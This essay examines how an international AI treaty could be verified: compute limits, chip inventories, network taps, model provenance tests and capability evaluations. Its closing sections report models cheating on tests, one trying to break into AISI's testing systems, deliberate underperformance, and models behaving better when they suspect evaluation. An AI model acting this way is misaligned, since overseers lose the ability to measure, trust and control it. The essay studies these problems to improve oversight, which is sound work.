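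American officials who visited exported computers in the 1990s could see where the machines were but not what they ran, so an AI treaty would also need checks on use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into four tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country made its declared models as it claims, that those models meet the agreed rules, that its known data centres do no undeclared work, and that it has no hidden data centres. A gap in any one of these checks would be enough for a country to cheat.

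### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher, Abecassis and their two co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, until someone knows how to do it safely. Others had proposed similar treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the nuclear and chemical treaties, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposed an agency that could lower a limit on computation as algorithms improved. The MIRI team drafted a 15-article treaty with specific numbers, which makes it easier to examine. They call the numbers guesses and accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

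The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its first Executive Council. A technical body under the council would run the inspections. The draft measures chips in "H100-equivalents", a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

| What the draft limits | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | Above 10^22 operations | The developer must report it in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it |
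| Post-training, including any new training of models older than the agreement | Above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Any training run | Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| A group of connected chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared site that inspectors monitor |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private owners would have to register. The team estimates that sixteen H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24. Each country would have 120 days to register its larger groups of chips and would update the register at least every 90 days. It would also give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

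The draft forbids superintelligence, which nobody can measure, so it needs a proxy, as the chemical treaty does. It handles purpose in a similar way, by presuming that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors do not have to prove that intent.

The limits would already be out of date if governments adopted them now. The team set the ban slightly below the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer could match that model a year later with 10^24 operations. If they improve sixfold, 10^24 operations could match a model that had taken 6 × 10^24. The team expected such progress and left some margin for it, but a year of progress uses up most or all of that margin.

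The draft treaty also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for training outside monitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. The team calls such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but sees no alternative, because better methods let developers train the same model with fewer chips. If efficiency triples each year, inspectors who now have to watch groups of 16 chips would have to watch groups of about five after one year and two after two years. Scher's own estimates for developers catching up with a leading model start at a sixteenfold gain a year, which would reduce the group to a single chip in the first year.

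It is doubtful that inspectors could enforce the research ban. The draft relies on interviews, tracking where former AI researchers work, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. These measures are feasible for large projects, since the leading companies have perhaps 5,000 technical staff, but the team concedes that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

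### Who could lower the limits

The technical body would test the models that developers train within the limits, to learn whether those limits still make sense. If waiting would be dangerous, the body's director-general could immediately change a compute limit, the 16-chip figure or the boundaries of the research ban. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and each council member would have a veto.

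The emergency power is much faster than the procedure that added the Novichoks to the chemical weapons schedules. At a sixfold yearly improvement, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 14% in 30 days, which hardly matters. But China or the United States could then restore the old limit by withholding its approval. Under the chemical treaty, no single state can block a change to the schedules, because members can make one by a two-thirds majority.

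The team presents the consensus requirement as protection against pressure to relax the rules, and it does protect against a vote to raise the limits. But if the research ban is imperfect, the limits become looser each year they aren't lowered, so a deadlock would have much the same effect as a decision to relax them.

### Chip production records and inventories

Under the draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to the data centre where its owner installs it. A factory that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inspectors would count chips as separate items, as the IAEA does with sealed fuel assemblies, so a warehouse recorded as holding 5,000 chips should hold exactly that number.

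Chips already in circulation are difficult to track. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for 125 hidden sites of 800 chips each. Investigators could compare sales records from chip makers and server companies with what owners declare, but records become less reliable once chips pass through several resellers. Some other plans would track only new chips, on the grounds that these will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

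Once inspectors have found a chip, they need to know that it stays where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares two ways to do this. Inspectors could visit, count the chips and install cameras, and they could start immediately. Alternatively, a chip could prove its rough location by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within a hundredth of a second must be within 1,500 km of the server. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, and the method fails if a government extracts the key and uses it to answer from somewhere else. Current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent that.

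An inventory shows a rival how much computing power a country has and where, though it reveals nothing about a company's models. The draft would also require countries to gather their chips into a limited number of sites, and it cites as an advantage that such sites are easier to disable. As a last resort, it allows members to sabotage or bomb the hardware of a country that breaks the rules. The inventory would therefore look like a list of targets to a military planner, and a government that expected the agreement to collapse might want to leave some chips out.

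### The smallest site that inspectors must find

The minimum size of a hidden site depends on the run and on how long its owner is willing to wait. An H100 working at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second and draws 700 watts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

| Training run (operations) | Chips needed for 100 days | Chips needed for one year | Power for the 100-day run |
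|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 7,900 | 20 megawatts |
| 2.8 × 10^24 | 810 | 220 | 0.6 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 290 | 79 | 0.2 megawatts |

The middle row is the same job as the top one after two years of sixfold improvement. (The MIRI team's own times are shorter because they assume less precise arithmetic, which lets each chip do about 10^15 operations a second.)

Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that intelligence services could probably locate those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. By this estimate, inspectors would probably find the 29,000-chip site. Two years of better algorithms would shrink it to a size that Scher and colleagues aren't confident could be found, and an owner willing to train for longer could make it smaller still. A run at the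 draft's limit of 10^24 operations would need only 290 chips for 100 days.

The methods for finding a data centre depend on its size. Large ones have substations and transmission lines, and they give off heat that satellites can detect. The team suggests sending inspectors into aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre. AMC Insights (2026) proposes a permanent monitoring network that would combine power-grid data with records of chip exports and cloud computing. Governments may be willing to share such data, since electricity records are less sensitive than most intelligence. But a site using 0.6 megawatts would not stand out on a national grid, so inspectors would depend on sales records, informants and smuggling investigations to find it.

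The draft's timetable allows for this. Authorities would start monitoring sites with more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by day 10 and those with more than 100 by day 100. They would have two years to find the rest. Most chips are in a few large sites, so inspectors would account for most of the world's computing power early. The long search for small sites would have been less of a problem when leading models needed tens of thousands of chips.

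Baker and colleagues analyse only the use of thousands of chips for several months. This is reasonable because it spares universities and small companies, but it leaves out the 800-chip site.

If one government suspects a hidden site in another country, the MIRI draft provides for a challenge inspection within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. The team says it modelled this on the chemical weapons treaty, but it reversed the voting rule. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object. Under the MIRI draft, it goes ahead only if the whole Executive Council agrees. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so each could veto any inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and the draft permits other members to act on credible evidence. But a refused inspection might then lead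 mainly to a military threat, which inspections were meant to avoid.

### Logging the work of declared chips

Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are being used for. In a method called compute accounting, the owner of a data centre logs the jobs that run on its chips. Inspectors check the log and add up the chip time those jobs used. The site passes if the remaining chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

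A run of 10^24 operations takes about 690,000 chip-hours at the speed used above. A site with 10,000 chips has 24 million chip-hours available in 100 days, so the forbidden run would use 2.9% of them. At a site with 100,000 chips, it would use only 0.29%. The largest data centres are the easiest to find, but they need the most accurate logs because a forbidden run would be a smaller share of their total use. The IAEA has the same problem accounting for plutonium in large plants.

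Logs are simple to keep, and cloud companies already record much of the same information for billing. By themselves, logs show only what the owner claims. They could also expose details such as how much a company spends on research and how many customers it has.

### Re-running a sample

To test a log, inspectors could rerun a random sample of the jobs and check whether the results match. This would be strong evidence, since the owner cannot easily invent a job that produces the right output. But the inspectors' machine would need the model's weights and perhaps customers' private messages. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, but admit that this is "a tall order".

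In June 2026, Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, proposed a way to do without shared trust. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data, but anyone who has the data can check that it matches. The system would work like this:

1. A device called a network tap copies the traffic going in and out of a group of chips. It sends the inspectors only hashes of that traffic, and the owner keeps the data.
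2. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random.
3. The owner puts the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre.
4. Those computers check the data against the hashes, run the job again and compare the results.
5. The inspectors receive a verdict and nothing else.

The sealed area would contain at least three separate sets of computers, including one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. No result could leave unless all the sets agreed on it. Simple glass splitters would send a copy of every result to both sides, so the owner could check that the inspectors received nothing else.

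Cankaya wants to avoid a shared machine because governments have no good way to prove that a complex chip is harmless. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing its chemical make-up so slightly that even an electron microscope would barely show it. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with very simple devices.

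This is a useful correction to the more optimistic account in Lawfare, which describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic of how the parties can inspect the code that does the checking. Lawfare argues that checking by code is better than checking by a person, because a person remembers whatever they see, while code can be written to pass on only what the parties agreed to share. Code can be written this way, but the parties would still have to trust the machine that runs it.

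Sampling is powerful if the records are complete. If a fraction *p* of them is false and inspectors check *n* at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose the owner of the 100,000-chip site falsifies 0.29% of its records to hide a run of 10^24 operations. About 1,000 checks would give inspectors a 95% chance of catching it, assuming that a check always exposes a false record. The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of records that are false, not on how many records the site has. Random visits under the biological protocol would have been far less effective, because most of the relevant sites would not have been on the list. Re-running would also miss some activity, because it can't test work on chips that have no tap.

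It could also produce false alarms. A result might fail to match because of a software fault, or because a cosmic ray changed one bit in a chip's memory. If one honest check in 10,000 failed, a system making 1,000 checks a day would raise a false alarm every ten days on average. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, but that a cheater could pass off violations as technical faults if inspectors ignored mismatches. The two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, and Cankaya leaves that procedure to others.

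No one has built the whole system, but the engineering groups Ulyssean and Amodo have made prototypes of network taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a design from 2026, estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The paper does not cover hidden chips. Taps would be easier to install on chips that serve customers than on chips that train models, because training moves far more data.

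### Classifying jobs by power and network traffic

Inspectors might be able to tell training from other work without seeing the data. When many copies of a model train together, they must constantly exchange updates to the weights. Copies that answer customers mostly run independently and send out only text. A limit on the traffic between groups of chips could therefore block large training runs and still let a company serve its customers.

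Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a limit on the data sent between two connected computers with two AI chips each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the computers, roughly 100,000 times the 10 or so kilobytes a second sent when answering text requests. They set the limit at 1 megabyte a second. Generating images stayed below it, with peaks of 700 kilobytes a second. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for that.

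They also tried a published training method that makes the computers exchange results much less often. This cut total traffic about a hundredfold, from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the training because each exchange produced a burst of at least 150 megabytes a second.

This is encouraging, but the trial used four chips and small models, and the computers' owner controlled the measuring software. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their version would be trivial to fool. A treaty would need limits built into the cables or other hardware, and Amodo has made a prototype of that kind.

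Reinforcement learning, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test, may be a more lasting problem, because a model attempting tasks in training looks much like one answering customers. Traffic limits also do not prevent training inside a single group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside and slow ones outside. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, one such group could reach the draft's post-training limit of 10^23 operations in about 23 days. The groups would have to be much smaller, or inspectors would need another way to check what happens inside them.

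Power use is a weaker clue than traffic volume. Training and other work can draw power in different patterns, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a government could disguise them unless inspectors had temporary access to the code to learn the patterns of undisguised jobs. Both methods expose little, since traffic volumes and power readings contain no customer data or weights, though they may reveal something about the models' size.

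### Whistleblowers and interviews

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. Three use technology: security features inside AI chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Using all six means a cheater would have to defeat every layer at once.

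Only the verification layers that rely on people are close to ready. The MIRI draft would protect anyone who reported a violation, cancel any contract that required them to keep quiet, and require member states to offer them and their families asylum. A whistleblower can reveal things no sensor would detect, such as a plan to cheat next year.

Insiders are more likely to expose a secret project when more people know about it. Suppose each insider has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it that year is more than 99% with 500 insiders and about 40% with 50. A real government would choose loyal people and watch them, so the chances would be lower. As hidden sites become smaller, they become harder for satellites to see, and also harder for informants to expose because they need fewer builders and technicians.

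Whistleblowers and interviews can also expose secrets unrelated to the treaty, because nobody can limit what a person remembers. Baker and colleagues therefore want whistleblowers to report privately and only on a narrow set of subjects. The draft, however, would require the technical body to pass everything it learned to the United States and China without filtering it. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show its code and data to inspectors from both countries, which are home to its main competitors. The OPCW, by contrast, keeps companies' production figures from other governments.

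### Training spread over many sites

If developers can train a model across many small data centres, inspectors may never find a site large enough to look suspicious. Scher and Thiergart say that sites with around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. This is one reason they propose tracking chips instead of buildings, since a chip counts the same wherever it is.

That answers the objection for registered chips, but the draft lets people keep groups of up to 16 chips without registering them. Eighteen such groups could perform 10^24 operations in 100 days if they worked together efficiently. The draft forbids owners to connect them for this purpose and bans research that would make it easier. Ordinary internet connections are also too slow for efficient training today. Preventing such training therefore depends on a technical obstacle that researchers outside the agreement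 could remove, and on a research ban that is hard to verify.

Countries that refuse to join are a related worry. MIRI argues that a coalition could control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing, so outsiders would have trouble getting enough hardware. This is convincing for large projects, but less so as the number of chips needed falls into the hundreds, because smugglers have already moved far more than that.

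### Waiting for the technology

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research before states could use them. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could reliably report their own use, even if a capable government tried to defeat them. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around both the chip features and the external devices until engineers make substantial progress. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

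AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes making up for missing technology by giving inspectors closer access. They would work beside the staff of laboratories and data centres, where they could examine the hardware, read records and question employees. The article compares hiding a training run under these conditions to taking off from an airport without the controllers noticing. The comparison seems right for a company whose government wants it to comply. It is less convincing if the government itself is cheating, because the government could choose which employees the inspectors met and which records they saw. Closer access also exposes more secrets, which worsens the trade-off between transparency and security.

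Under the draft, the owner must switch off any group of chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors stay to make sure the chips remain off. Inspectors could do this today, and it would reveal almost no secrets because the chips would not be running. But AI companies earn their money by running those chips, and governments would have to accept the lost revenue until the verification technology was ready. A government might agree to that if it feared superintelligence as much as the MIRI team does, but probably not if it only wanted to slow down a rival.

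Delay also makes verification harder. The team judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on stopping new training. That judgement would be hard to defend now. Once finished models can do such research, inspectors also have to check what people use them for, which the team considers much harder. Traffic limits would not help, because a model sends out text whether it is doing forbidden research or answering a customer.

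## Copied, fine-tuned and openly released models

Inspecting chips can stop someone from training a new model, but it comes too late for a model that already exists. Inspectors would then need to find out who has copies of it, which other models people have made from it, and what those models can do.

### Copies and exact matches

The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes about two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection. Copying needs almost no compute, so inspectors who watch chips and power lines would not notice it.

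When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them. The developer can later delete them from its own website, but not from the computers of people who already have them. A treaty could forbid a country from keeping a particular model, but inspectors could never confirm that the country had deleted every copy.

If a country has promised to run only approved models, inspectors could check which model a declared data centre is running by comparing the hash, or digital fingerprint, of its weights file with that of the approved one. But changing even one weight produces an unrelated hash, as does fine-tuning the model or saving its weights with fewer digits. Hashes are therefore useful only when the owner wants the file to match, because an owner who wants to hide where a model came from can easily change the hash.

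### Tracing a modified model

Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them survive a lot of further training. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, look for these traces in the weights. A model contains many thousands of hidden units, small parts of the calculation whose order doesn't affect the result. If two developers train models separately, the twelfth unit in a layer of one model has no particular connection to the twelfth unit in the other. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, those two units are usually still each other's closest match. The test pairs up the most similar units and calculates how likely they would be to line up so well by chance.

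It confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2. It also recognised a Llama 2 descendant that had been further trained on 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2.

A cheater could defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that first matches units by how they respond to the same inputs. This test still worked after they retrained whole layers from scratch, though it does not give exact probabilities.

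Inspectors might also need to know which of two related models came first, for instance if a treaty had different rules for models that predate it. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) work this out in *Witness Overlap* by using a third model from the same family. Fine-tuning the same parent for two different purposes usually changes its weights in unrelated directions. But the directions from one child to the parent and to the other child partly coincide, because both lead back towards the parent. The model from which the directions to the other two differ most is therefore probably the parent.

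These methods need the weights, which a government would be reluctant to give a rival's inspectors. The sealed computers Cankaya proposes could run the comparison if they are built.

Inspectors without access to a model's weights could only ask it questions and study its answers. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) pick 40 multiple-choice questions on which the original model consistently gives the same wrong answer, one that unrelated models seldom give. A suspect model that makes the same mistakes is probably related to the original.

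Developers can also plant a mark in a model in advance. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tests a fingerprint that appears in a model's answers on a chosen subject. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's wording. The watermark can also reveal distillation, in which a "student" model is trained on the outputs of a "teacher" model.

| What the inspector has | Source | Correct results | False alarms |
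|---|---|---|---|
| Both models' weights | Zhu and colleagues | All 69 related pairs among 21 models | Inspector sets the rate |
| Weights of three related models | Li and colleagues | Right order for 95.3% of parent–child pairs | Does not apply |
| Answers only | Zhang and colleagues | 87.8% of related pairs | 1% |
| Answers, with a planted fingerprint | *The Shape of Ownership* | 87–99% of test questions after light fine-tuning | None seen |
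| A student's texts, with a watermark in the teacher | *WoE Wrote It?* | 79–81% of texts | 1.3–1.4% |

Suppose inspectors test 1,000 models, ten of which derive from a forbidden one. They would find about nine of the ten, but a 1% false-alarm rate would lead them to wrongly accuse about ten others, so more than half of their accusations would be false. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that helps somewhat, because it lets inspectors cap the error rate in advance. When two of 50 candidates were true relatives, the method's list included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) also controls false alarms. It relies on models memorizing the last examples they trained on better than the first, so a derivative's answers reflect the order of the original's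 training data. The original developer would have to supply a record of that order.

The published rates also depend heavily on test conditions. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, four older question-based methods caught only 7% to 19% of related pairs at the same false-alarm rate. The method from *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) scored lowest. But when Li and colleagues used another of the four on their own collection, it missed only 14 of 160 related pairs and raised one false alarm in 2,400. The form of the questions seems to explain part of the difference. Zhang's team often sent plain text to the original model and a chat-style prompt to the suspect, and the older methods did much better when both received plain text.

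None of the models in Zhang's tests had an owner who was trying to avoid detection. An owner who knew that the questions came from a public collection could train the model to answer them differently. Zhang's team says its scores should not be the sole basis for enforcement. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) points out that planted marks have a different weakness, because the developer must add them while it still controls the model. They cannot help with weights that are already public, and a government training a secret model would have no reason to mark it.

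Distillation is the hardest case because the student may inherit none of the teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a student as an independent model. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, trained students on the outputs of known teachers and then tried to identify the right teacher among four candidates. For two of the three teachers, the standard likelihood measures never identified the right one from the student alone. Comparing the student with an earlier version of itself identified the teacher nearly every time. A company in a licensing dispute might be able to obtain that earlier version, but a state hiding a violation would be unlikely to provide it.

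### The European rule on modified models

Even when everyone agrees where a model came from, a regulator has to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

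Training the largest Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the line for that model is

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

At the speed assumed for the earlier examples, this would take about 3,700 chips running for 100 days. A company that fine-tuned the model with 10^24 operations would use 2.6% of the original compute and have none of a provider's duties. A company whose fine-tuning crossed the line would have to document its changes. It would also have to assess and reduce serious risks, because the original model is above the European threshold for systemic risk.

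Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the figure, the guidelines instead set the line at a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the line for Llama.

The rule sensibly spares the many small companies that adapt a model to their own business, and it leaves the original developer responsible for the original model. But it is an odd measure of danger, because the more compute the original took, the more a modifier can add without becoming responsible. Someone who started from a model trained with 10^26 operations could add 3 × 10^25, which is three times the amount at which the law presumes that a model trained from scratch poses a systemic risk.

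Modifications can also accumulate. If three companies in turn each added 30% of the original compute, the total would nearly double, but none of them would cross the threshold unless the Commission counted their work together. The Commission expected few modifiers to reach the threshold at first, and it can revise the guidelines without a new law. But it would usually have to rely on modifiers to report how much compute they had used.

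### The American rule on exporting weights

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to control model weights through its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) above a training threshold, initially set at 10^26 operations. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning cited an estimate that only two publicly available models had exceeded this threshold.

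The rule exempted published weights, which anyone abroad could already download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. If a company published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer would no longer need a licence. The threshold would rise automatically with the best open model.

This is reasonable for an export control, since there is little point in keeping a model from a foreign buyer who can download a better one for free. It also avoids the long delays that made the 1990s computer limits outdated. But any developer, including one in a rival country, could loosen the American control by publishing a large model. In an arms control treaty, the same rule would let one party raise the limit for everyone.

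The comparison between open and closed models also relied on training compute. If better algorithms let an open model trained with 10^25 operations match a closed model trained with 10^26, the closed model would still need a licence, even though withholding it would achieve little.

The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework, two days before companies had to start complying. It objected to the burden on American companies and to the damage to relations with countries that would have faced limits on buying chips. The moving threshold was a minor part of the dispute and was never tested in practice.

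### How much a little compute can add

The European rule is based on the assumption that a modification matters roughly in proportion to the compute it uses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, presented evidence that this is often wrong in a 2025 article written with members of a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training used 90% to 99% of all training compute. Since then, developers have found other ways to use compute that can add much more capability per operation.

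| Change | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o to o1-high: reasoning training and longer thinking | Probably under 10% of GPT-4o's first stage | 48% to 77% on hard science questions; 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | About a fifth of the first stage | 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition |
| DistilBERT, an early example of distillation | 3% of the teacher's training compute | 97% of the teacher's capabilities |
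| OpenAI's o3 with added tools | No extra training | Clearly better than o3 alone |

OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o, so the first row is Epoch's best guess. Epoch also thinks that using the same extra compute for more first-stage training would hardly have changed the scores.

R1-Zero shows the weakness of a one-third line. A separate company could have given DeepSeek's base model the same reinforcement learning, raising its competition score sevenfold, without becoming a new provider. Training the base model took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Reinforcement learning at a fifth of that would take 6 × 10^23, which about 170 chips could do in 100 days. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 operations on post-training would have forbidden this, but inspectors would have had to find a site with about 170 chips.

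Reasoning training may not keep using so little compute. Epoch reported that the compute used for it was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for the original training, and could soon make up most of the total. Post-training at the largest companies may therefore become almost as easy for inspectors to notice as the original training. This would help inspectors less with a country that was trying to catch up, because it could start from published weights or learn from the outputs of a stronger model.

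Distillation also makes it unclear which compute the rules should count. Most rules count the student model's training run but not the much larger run that produced the teacher. The European guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but the American executive order of 2023 did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this data took about a quarter of the first-stage compute budget.

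Experiments from 2026 suggest that training a model on another model's outputs still works well. Rawat and colleagues trained 24 small models on the outputs of larger ones, and 19 improved. In *WoE Wrote It?*, the accuracy of models trained this way was only 2.4% to 3.1% lower than that of the models they learned from. A treaty that limited training would therefore also need someone to monitor how customers use strong models, since a customer can collect outputs in bulk and train on them. AI companies already look for this in account records and network addresses, but an inspector who saw those records would also learn a lot about innocent customers.

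Users can add capability after all training has ended by letting a model think longer or try more often. If it solves a problem in 5% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

Making many attempts at a task only helps if the user can tell which one worked. Reinforcement learning has the same limit, because it needs a way to score the attempts. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, found in November 2026 that models kept improving on tasks with answers a computer can check but were weaker where judgment was needed. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the designs useful. A small amount of extra compute probably improves a model's skill at breaking into computers, where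 success is obvious, much more than its ability to plan a research programme.

### Testing what a model can do

If compute is a poor guide, inspectors could test the model directly. This would work for any model they could access, whether its developer trained it from scratch, fine-tuned it or copied it. Governments have some experience with such tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years.

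AI companies already set themselves limits based on what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the higher level if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached the lower level but not the higher one.

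Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. The general public gets Fable, which refuses more requests about biology and hacking, while vetted customers get Mythos. An inspector who tested only the public version would learn how well the safeguards work but could badly underestimate what the model can do without them. Someone who stole the weights could run them without the company's filters, so treaty inspectors would need to test the model with as few safeguards as possible.

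The result also depends on how hard the testers try. They can give the model tools, better instructions, more time or some fine-tuning, and any of these can turn a failure into a success. Suppose a model fails a task 300 times in a row. If the attempts are independent, inspectors can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below 1%. But a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average would fail all 300 about 22% of the time, and a user who made 1,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. Different tools could also change the success rate itself. The full title of METR's update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

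A high test score can also be misleading, because some models cheat. In one hacking test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model tried to get into the institute's testing systems by writing and running code on an outside service. If it had succeeded, a careless tester might have given it a high score for a skill it hadn't shown.

Under a treaty, the owner would also have a reason to make the model underperform. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, summarises AISI's finding that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when instructed to. AISI had no evidence at the time of models doing so on their own. That is only partly reassuring for arms control, because a government that wanted to pass an inspection could give the instruction or train the model to behave as if it had received one.

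### Models that notice the test

Models increasingly recognise that they are being tested. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. One test examined alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In 96% of its runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

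The 96% figure does not mean that the model changed its behaviour in 96% of runs, or even that it decided it was in a test. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring an effect. The company found that awareness of being tested influenced a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong). As cheema complains, the company gave little idea of how much the behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse.

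A small experiment by another LessWrong user suggests that telling a model about a test can make it behave much better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that they could complete by cheating. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the result comes from a single kind of task.

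Reading the model's written reasoning helps less than it used to. In AISI's tests, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. A model that can do this could also recognise that it is being tested without showing it in the text. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of these changes came faster than they had expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

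Models that recognise when they are being tested undermine tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. A model can look safe by behaving well whenever it thinks someone is watching, but to look weak it has to fail convincingly at things it can do, across many tasks and for testers who may retrain it. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that outside testers need access to a model's internals as well as its answers. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American think tank IAPS, recommends that policymakers ensure that people can still read models' reasoning and that outside testers get meaningful access. Access to the internals would make a failed test more convincing, but it would also expose the weights that a rival most wants to steal, so testers might have to work in the owner's building, on its machines and under its observation.

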